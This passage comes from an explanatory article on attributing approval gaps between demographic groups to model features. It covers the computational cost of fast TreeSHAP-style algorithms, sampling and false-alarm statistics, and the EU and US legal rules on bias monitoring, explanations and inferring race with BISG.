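where n is the number of predictions, m the number of baseline rows, T the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. With 100 trees of depth 6 and 64 leaves each, the example needs about 4 × 10¹² steps.

The number of steps in newer algorithms is not proportional to n × m. At a given leaf, a baseline row affects the result only through which splits on the path to that leaf it passes. A path with six splits has at most 64 such patterns, so the software counts once how many baseline rows show each pattern and reuses the counts for every applicant. In the example this takes about 4 × 10¹⁰ steps, a hundred times fewer than pairing every applicant with every baseline row, and adding baseline rows adds almost no computation.

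Nadel and Wettenstein tested their algorithm, WOODELF, on 3 million network connections with 127 features and 4.9 million baseline rows. It took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU. The best earlier method took 44 minutes, and they estimate that the SHAP library would take 8 years.

Deep trees are harder because the number of patterns grows quickly with depth. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduced that growth from a factor of 3 per level to about 2. The test used 100 trees, 118,108 card transactions and 472,432 baseline rows. Times marked with an asterisk are extrapolations.

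| Tree depth | SHAP library | Earlier fast method | WOODELF | WOODELF-HD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 days* | 186 seconds | 12 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 12 | 97 days* | 3.8 hours | 58 minutes | 104 seconds |
| 15 | 134 days* | 12.8 hours* | 36 hours* | 285 seconds |
| 21 | 209 days* | Out of memory | Out of memory | 3 hours |

The SHAP library is faster in ordinary use than its figures suggest, because its running time is proportional to the number of baseline rows and the operator in the example has only 100. At the speeds in the table, explaining a million predictions would take about an hour and a half with trees of depth 6 and about four hours with trees of depth 12. The new algorithms are most useful to an operator who wants a large baseline, for example because 100 rows drawn at random contain only about five people from a group that makes up 5 percent of applicants.

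According to Nadel and Wettenstein, the SHAP library's tree software uses only the first 100 baseline rows, however many the analyst supplies, and gives no warning. If the analyst has sorted the file from oldest to newest, the baseline will be the 100 oldest applications. Shuffling the rows first avoids this.

### Reusing attributions for many groups

Operators usually compare more than two groups. Six groups make 15 pairs, and adding age bands or combinations of sex and race makes many more. FairCanary (Ghosh et al.) reuses stored attributions, so extra pairs add little computation. For six groups and 50 features, it needs 300 averages and 750 subtractions, with no model calls.

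The additive Wasserstein method of Miroshnikov and colleagues would need 15 Shapley calculations. Ghosh and colleagues describe FairCanary as an order of magnitude faster, arguing that exact Shapley values take exponential time, approximations still take more than linear time, and FairCanary does the computationally intensive step only once. This is a convincing reason to expect the advantage to grow with the number of pairs, but they publish no run times, so the factor of ten remains unmeasured. The speedup would also depend on the implementation, since Miroshnikov and colleagues reduce the computation in their method by treating groups of related features as single players.

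An operator who already explains every prediction can reuse those attributions to calculate each feature's share of the gap with almost no extra computation. Otherwise, the operator still has to make the 5.1 × 10¹⁰ model calls or compute attributions for only a sample of predictions.

A lender can also divide its approval gap among the input features without extra model calls if the software records whether each made-up row's score clears the cut-off when it scores the row. The same random orders then give attributions for the decision. If the software saves only the final attributions of the score, the lender has to run the calculation again.

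### How many people a share needs

The standard error of a gap share is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the feature's attributions in a group and n is the number of people in it. Suppose s is 0.1 in both groups, on a score from 0 to 1. With 10,000 people in group A and 500 in group B, the standard error is 0.0046. Group B alone contributes 0.0045, so explaining a million more people from group A would make almost no difference. A share smaller than about 0.009 could be due to chance.

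The census experiment, which includes few high-earning women, shows the same effect. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues report that the variance of the true-positive rate was 5.7 times as large for women as for men.

An operator who computes attributions for only a sample of applicants should therefore sample each group separately. Suppose group B makes up 5 percent of the million applicants.

| Predictions explained | From group A | From group B | Standard error of a share |
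|---|---|---|---|
| All | 950,000 | 50,000 | 0.0005 |
| 20,000 at random | 19,000 | 1,000 | 0.0032 |
| 20,000, half from each group | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0014 |

The balanced sample takes the same amount of compute as the random one and has less than half the error. Each group's average is still correct because the operator averages within groups. For figures about all applicants together, the operator has to weight the groups by their real sizes.

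The random feature orders also add some noise. *Shapley Values* shows that the distribution of the error in such sampling estimates approaches a bell curve as the number of samples grows, so an analyst can calculate a margin of error. Using more orders reduces the noise in one applicant's explanation. For a group average, using fewer orders and more people is better, since errors for different people tend to cancel if each person gets new random orders. Suppose the noise from a single order also has a standard deviation of 0.1. With ten orders for each of 10,000 people, a group average has a standard error of 0.0010. Two orders for each of 50,000 people require the same number of model calls and reduce the standard error to 0.0005.

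### False alarms

Suppose the operator compares five groups with a sixth and tests the share of each of 50 features for a change every day, at the 5 percent level. In 30 days that makes 50 × 5 × 30 = 7,500 tests. If nothing has changed, about 375 of them will be significant. Tests of related features use the same applicants, so the false alarms will tend to come in clusters, which can look like a real fault. At 15 minutes each, dismissing them would take an analyst about 94 hours a month.

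Dividing the scores into bins makes this worse, because ten bins produce ten times as many tests, each with a tenth of the people. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that users will need guidance on how many bins to use and how sensitive to make the alarm.

The operator can reduce the false alarms in several ways, each with a drawback:

- A stricter threshold, 5 percent divided by 7,500, leaves a 1 in 20 chance of even one false alarm in the month. But with 500 people in the small group, a share must then change by about 0.021 before it triggers an alarm, instead of 0.009. That would still catch the fall of 0.06 in women's average score in the first lender's April figures if one feature caused most of it.
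- Testing only the five total gaps each day cuts the number of tests to 150 and the false alarms to seven or eight. The operator looks at the shares only after an alarm, and so misses two faults that cancel each other.
- Requiring a significant change in the same direction on two consecutive days leaves about nine false alarms a month, if each day brings different applicants. A real fault then goes unreported for an extra day.

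The tests can be slow if the operator estimates the margin of error by resampling. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues needed 78 to 99 minutes for each of their five ways of dividing the gap, using 1,000 resamples on 56 processor cores. Their formula for the margin of error took about 8 minutes for all five. For gap shares calculated from stored attributions, the operator can use the ordinary two-sample formula, which needs only each group's averages and variances, and can calculate these in a single pass through the data.

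### Storage and computing capacity

At 4 bytes per number, storing 50 attributions for each of a million daily predictions takes 200 megabytes a day, or 73 gigabytes a year. Storing them for a daily sample of 20,000 predictions takes 4 megabytes a day. The operator could store only each group's averages and variances, but would be unable to define new groups or bins later.

Some of the fast tree algorithms also need space for precomputed tables. *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) gives figures for a LinkedIn model that predicted which members would buy a Premium subscription. The model had 400 trees with a maximum depth of 12 and scored 20 million members a week. The original TreeSHAP would have needed an estimated 14.7 hours on 100 cores to explain one week's scores. The faster version's tables would take about 12 gigabytes of disk space but only 30 megabytes of memory at a time, because they can be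 read one tree at a time.

The operator also has to keep the original inputs to recompute earlier shares if the baseline changes. Recomputing a year of daily samples of 20,000 predictions takes about 3.7 × 10¹¹ model calls, or a little over four days on the server in the example.

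## What the law asks for, and which group data it allows

Neither EU law nor US federal law requires an operator to divide a group gap among its model's inputs. Several rules require similar work, such as testing for bias, monitoring a model in use or giving reasons to a person who is refused. An EU lender may record applicants' sex under ordinary data-protection rules and, under strict conditions, may use their ethnicity to look for bias. For most loans other than home loans, a US lender is not allowed to ask about either, so it usually infers race from names and addresses.

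### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. These include models that score people's creditworthiness, rank job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. Providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into service, have different duties from deployers, who use it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both a provider and a deployer.

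The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A high-risk system already in use by the relevant date stays almost entirely outside the Act until its design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030. Drift does not change a model's design, so a bank's old model keeps this exemption even if its group gap doubles because different people apply.

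Article 10 of the amended Act, as published in the European Commission's online guide, requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. This duty covers the data used to build a model. If a field breaks after launch, as the education field does in the simulated salary data, the monitoring duties apply instead.

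Those duties come from two articles. According to the same European Commission guide, Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. That probably includes watching for bias, but the article does not specify how to measure a gap or require anyone to trace one to its inputs. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, and the template could be more specific.

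*Article 26* of the European Commission's guide requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, to make sure that the input data is representative where they control it, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. A lender that kept the logs only for the minimum period would often delete them before it knew who had defaulted. A deployer with reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Gap shares would help the deployer find the input responsible, but the article does not require them.

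The Act comes closest to requiring a feature-level account in *Annex IV*, which lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. One item is "the relevance of the different parameters", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A ranking of features by overall importance would probably satisfy this. The annex also requires accuracy figures for specific groups. A provider can therefore document which inputs matter and how accurate the model is for each group without explaining how the inputs contribute to differences between groups.

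Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, describes the Act as combining non-discrimination law with fairness concepts from machine learning. The Act does not specify which fairness measure to use, although the gap in Amsterdam's first welfare model looked small on one measure and large on another. Technical standards may eventually settle such questions, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by the time of the update, and it covers quality management.

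### A right to reasons, for one person

Article 86 of the Act gives a person the right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article formally applies from August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems don't apply until December 2027.

EU data-protection law already provides a similar right. A mobile-phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

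The older US equivalent is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), under which a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, describes two baselines a lender can use to choose reasons from a scoring model. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or below the average of all applicants.

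The reasons for refusals can point to a different feature from the one behind the gap. In the earlier example, the two groups are equally large, and everyone in group A earns 60 thousand while everyone in group B earns 50 thousand. Half of group A have two late payments, half of group B have three, and the rest of both groups have none. At a cut-off of 710, the lender approves only the people in group A with no late payments.

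| Refused applicants | Share of refusals | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, two late payments | One third | Late payments |
| Group B, three late payments | One third | Late payments |
| Group B, no late payments | One third | Income |

Both of the commentary's methods produce these reasons. Late payments are the main reason in two thirds of refusals, but income accounts for the whole 50-point gap in approval rates. A lender that used its refusal letters to find the source of the gap would look at late payments instead of income.

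### When a court asks about the gap

EU non-discrimination law can force an operator to explain a gap after someone complains. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Once the complainant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the operator must prove that there was none.

The Court of Justice applied this idea to an opaque pay system in 1989, in a case against the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. The company paid its workers supplements for flexibility, training and seniority, and the men earned about 7 percent more on average than the women. Because the women could not tell how Danfoss had set the supplements, the court required the company to show how it had applied each criterion. This requirement is very close to dividing a gap by feature, though a court might treat a credit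 model differently from pay.

A 2023 directive on pay goes further and applies even without a lawsuit. If the average pay of women and men in the same category of work differs by at least 5 percent, and the employer neither justifies the gap nor closes it within six months, the employer must examine the reasons jointly with workers' representatives.

US law has a three-step test for disparate impact, which means a neutral practice that harms one group more than another:

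1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a substantially worse result for a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

In employment cases, a plaintiff must show at the first step which practice causes the disparity, but may challenge the whole decision process as one practice if its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". Gap shares could support the argument that a hiring model's inputs can be separated. The opposing side could point out that the shares of correlated inputs change with the method and the baseline.

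Gap shares also help at the second step, because a lender can check whether the inputs that produce most of the gap also predict default. The third step concerns the whole model. Suppose the first lender's model has an AUC of 0.800 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.76, and a second model has an AUC of 0.795 and a ratio of 0.85. The statutes do not specify how much accuracy a business must give up, so the lender and the person suing can disagree about whether the second model meets the same need. In the FinRegLab trial, automated searches found models like the second more reliably than lists of features did.

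### The federal retreat in lending

The US government stopped applying this test to lending in 2025 and 2026. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, proposed a matching change that November.

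Husch Blackwell (2026), a law firm, reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The final rule removes the "effects test", Regulation B's term for disparate impact, and states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. It took effect on 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

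The statute has not changed, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which represents them. This is the second suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

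A lender that stops measuring gaps still takes a legal risk. ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. But applicants have five years to sue, so they can still challenge decisions made before July 2026. The CFPB's rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and, as the Supreme Court held in 2015, allows disparate-impact claims. Intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a proxy, also remains illegal.

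States enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over matters that included its underwriting model. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested the model for disparate impact, and that one input, the average default rate at the applicant's college, put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The attorney general thus traced a group gap to a single feature, although no rule had required Earnest to do that analysis.

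### New York City and Colorado

New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools, but the audits do not have to explain their results. Since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

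The employer does not have to reach any particular ratio or find out which inputs lower it. The city does not accept audits that rely on inferred race or sex, so an employer whose applicants skip the demographic questions may have too little data. In that case the auditor may use test data.

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI was broader. It required deployers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, assess their systems every year, and give people the principal reasons for adverse decisions. But it did not require them to break down group gaps by feature. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 to leave time for revisions, so operators there should check the current statute.

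### Using sensitive data in the EU

EU data-protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The lender from the April example could compare men and women if it had an ordinary legal ground for using the data, but it would need a specific exception to compare ethnic groups.

The AI Act now contains such an exception. The original law gave it only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a, which the European Union added in July 2026 and which already applies, extends it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. The reason, according to the amending regulation's preamble, is that a deployer's own actions can also cause bias. Article 4a explicitly does not require these operators to look for bias. Data-protection authorities had urged lawmakers to limit the exception to what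 is strictly necessary (National Law Review, 2026), and the final text includes that standard.

The conditions affect how an operator could calculate gap shares:

| Condition | Consequence for gap shares |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough | The operator must record why it needs real ethnicity data |
| Only authorised staff have access, with limits on reuse | The team that runs the model should not see the labels |
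| No other party receives or accesses the data | An outside vendor's tool probably has to run on the operator's own systems |
| The operator deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends | The operator cannot recompute old shares with a new baseline |

The calculation suits these conditions fairly well because it needs the group label only at the end. One team can compute every applicant's attributions without knowing anyone's ethnicity. A second team can then match the attributions with the labels, calculate each group's averages and variances, and delete the labels. Averages and variances for large groups reveal little about any individual, so the operator can keep them to track the shares over time.

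Some precision is lost, because the operator has to know everyone's group to explain equal numbers of people from each. It is also unsettled whether dividing a gap among input features counts as strictly necessary. Detecting the gap requires only approval rates by group, so the operator would have to argue that it cannot correct the gap without knowing where it comes from.

### How lenders infer race

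Regulation B generally bars a lender from asking about an applicant's race, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is home loans, for which federal rules require lenders to collect race, ethnicity and sex. Lenders may also ask as part of a formal test of their own compliance. For credit cards and car loans, they usually estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

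BISG combines two census figures. The first is the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to each group. The second is the fraction of each group's national population that lives in the applicant's neighbourhood. The method multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid s)\,P(g\mid r')}$$

Here r is the group, s the surname and g the neighbourhood. Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and half the people with the applicant's surname belong to each. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 of every 100,000 members of group B and 1 of every 100,000 members of group A. The probability that the applicant belongs to group B is then 0.5 × 4 / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8. The formula assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

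Many analysts turn the probability into a label with a threshold, and some labels will be wrong. Let a be the fraction of people labelled A who really belong to group A, and b the same fraction for group B. If the errors are unrelated to the features, the measured gap share is

$$\hat G_i=(a+b-1)\,G_i$$

This follows because each labelled group is a mixture of the two real groups. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.80, every share shrinks to 75 percent of its true size. The order of the features stays the same, and dividing by 0.75 recovers the true shares.

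But errors are usually related to the features, because the method uses the applicant's address. In the two-input credit example, group A earns 60 thousand on average and group B earns 50 thousand. Suppose half of group B live in areas where BISG correctly identifies them as group B, and earn 44 thousand. The other half live in mostly group A areas, where BISG does not identify them as group B, and earn 56 thousand. Both halves average 1.5 late payments, and groups A and B are equally large.

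| Labels | Income's share | Late payments' share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Random errors (a = 0.95, b = 0.80) | 15 | 11 | 26 |
| Unrecognised members of group B left out | 32 | 15 | 47 |
| Unrecognised members of group B counted as A | 29 | 10 | 39 |

In the last two rows, income looks more important than it is. The distortion is likely to be worst for inputs closely tied to an address, such as local house prices, because the label is partly based on the address.

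Analysts can avoid thresholds by counting each person partly in each group, according to the probabilities, but this creates a different error. If everyone has a probability of 0.5, both groups have the same weighted averages and every feature's share of the gap is zero, whatever the real gap. In less extreme cases, the method understates any part of the gap that exists among people with the same surname and neighbourhood.

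Inferred labels can also make the gap appear to drift when it hasn't. Suppose a marketing campaign brings in applicants from mixed neighbourhoods, and the factor a + b − 1 falls from 0.75 to 0.60. If the errors are random, the measured gap falls from 26 to 21 points while the true gap stays at 35. An operator should track how many people the method classifies confidently, and avoid changing census tables partway through a series of measurements. A lender that also offers mortgages can estimate the error rates from mortgage applicants whose race it has on record, though those applicants may differ from its credit-card applicants.

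The EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that the special protection for sensitive data extends to data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. A lender that infers ethnicity from surnames therefore needs an exception, such as Article 4a.

### Should operators hold protected data?

The main argument for allowing the use of group data is that an operator cannot calculate a gap, or each feature's share of it, without knowing who belongs to each group. Inferred group labels are a poor substitute because they can lead the operator to attribute the gap to the wrong feature. Amsterdam had to compare its model's results by sex and nationality to discover that the bias had changed direction.

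The main argument against collecting group data is that operators can misuse it. In December 2021 the Dutch data-protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data in childcare benefits. The administration had kept records of second nationality that it should have deleted, and had used applicants' nationality to help select cases for checks. Sensitive records can also leak. A loan officer who can see an applicant's ethnicity may act on it, which US rules against asking about race aim to prevent.

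Self-reported group data can also be unreliable. If applicants who distrust the lender are less likely to answer, and also differ in income or payment history, the shares will be wrong for much the same reason as with BISG. Collecting the answers separately from the application and explaining their purpose may reduce the problem but will not remove it.

Lawyers also object that a lender's own analysis can become evidence against it. A record that one input produces most of a racial gap could help someone who sues, especially if the lender did nothing about it. Setting different cut-offs by race to correct the gap is also risky, because US law generally forbids treating people differently because of their race. Using race labels to choose one model for everyone is easier to defend, although it also takes race into account.

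The case for access to group labels is strongest when the operator separates the people who hold the labels from those who make decisions. The Dutch tax administration instead used nationality to select cases. Separation is practical for computing gap shares because the model never needs the label and the analysts need it only to form group averages. But separation does not protect against leaks or oblige anyone to act on the results.
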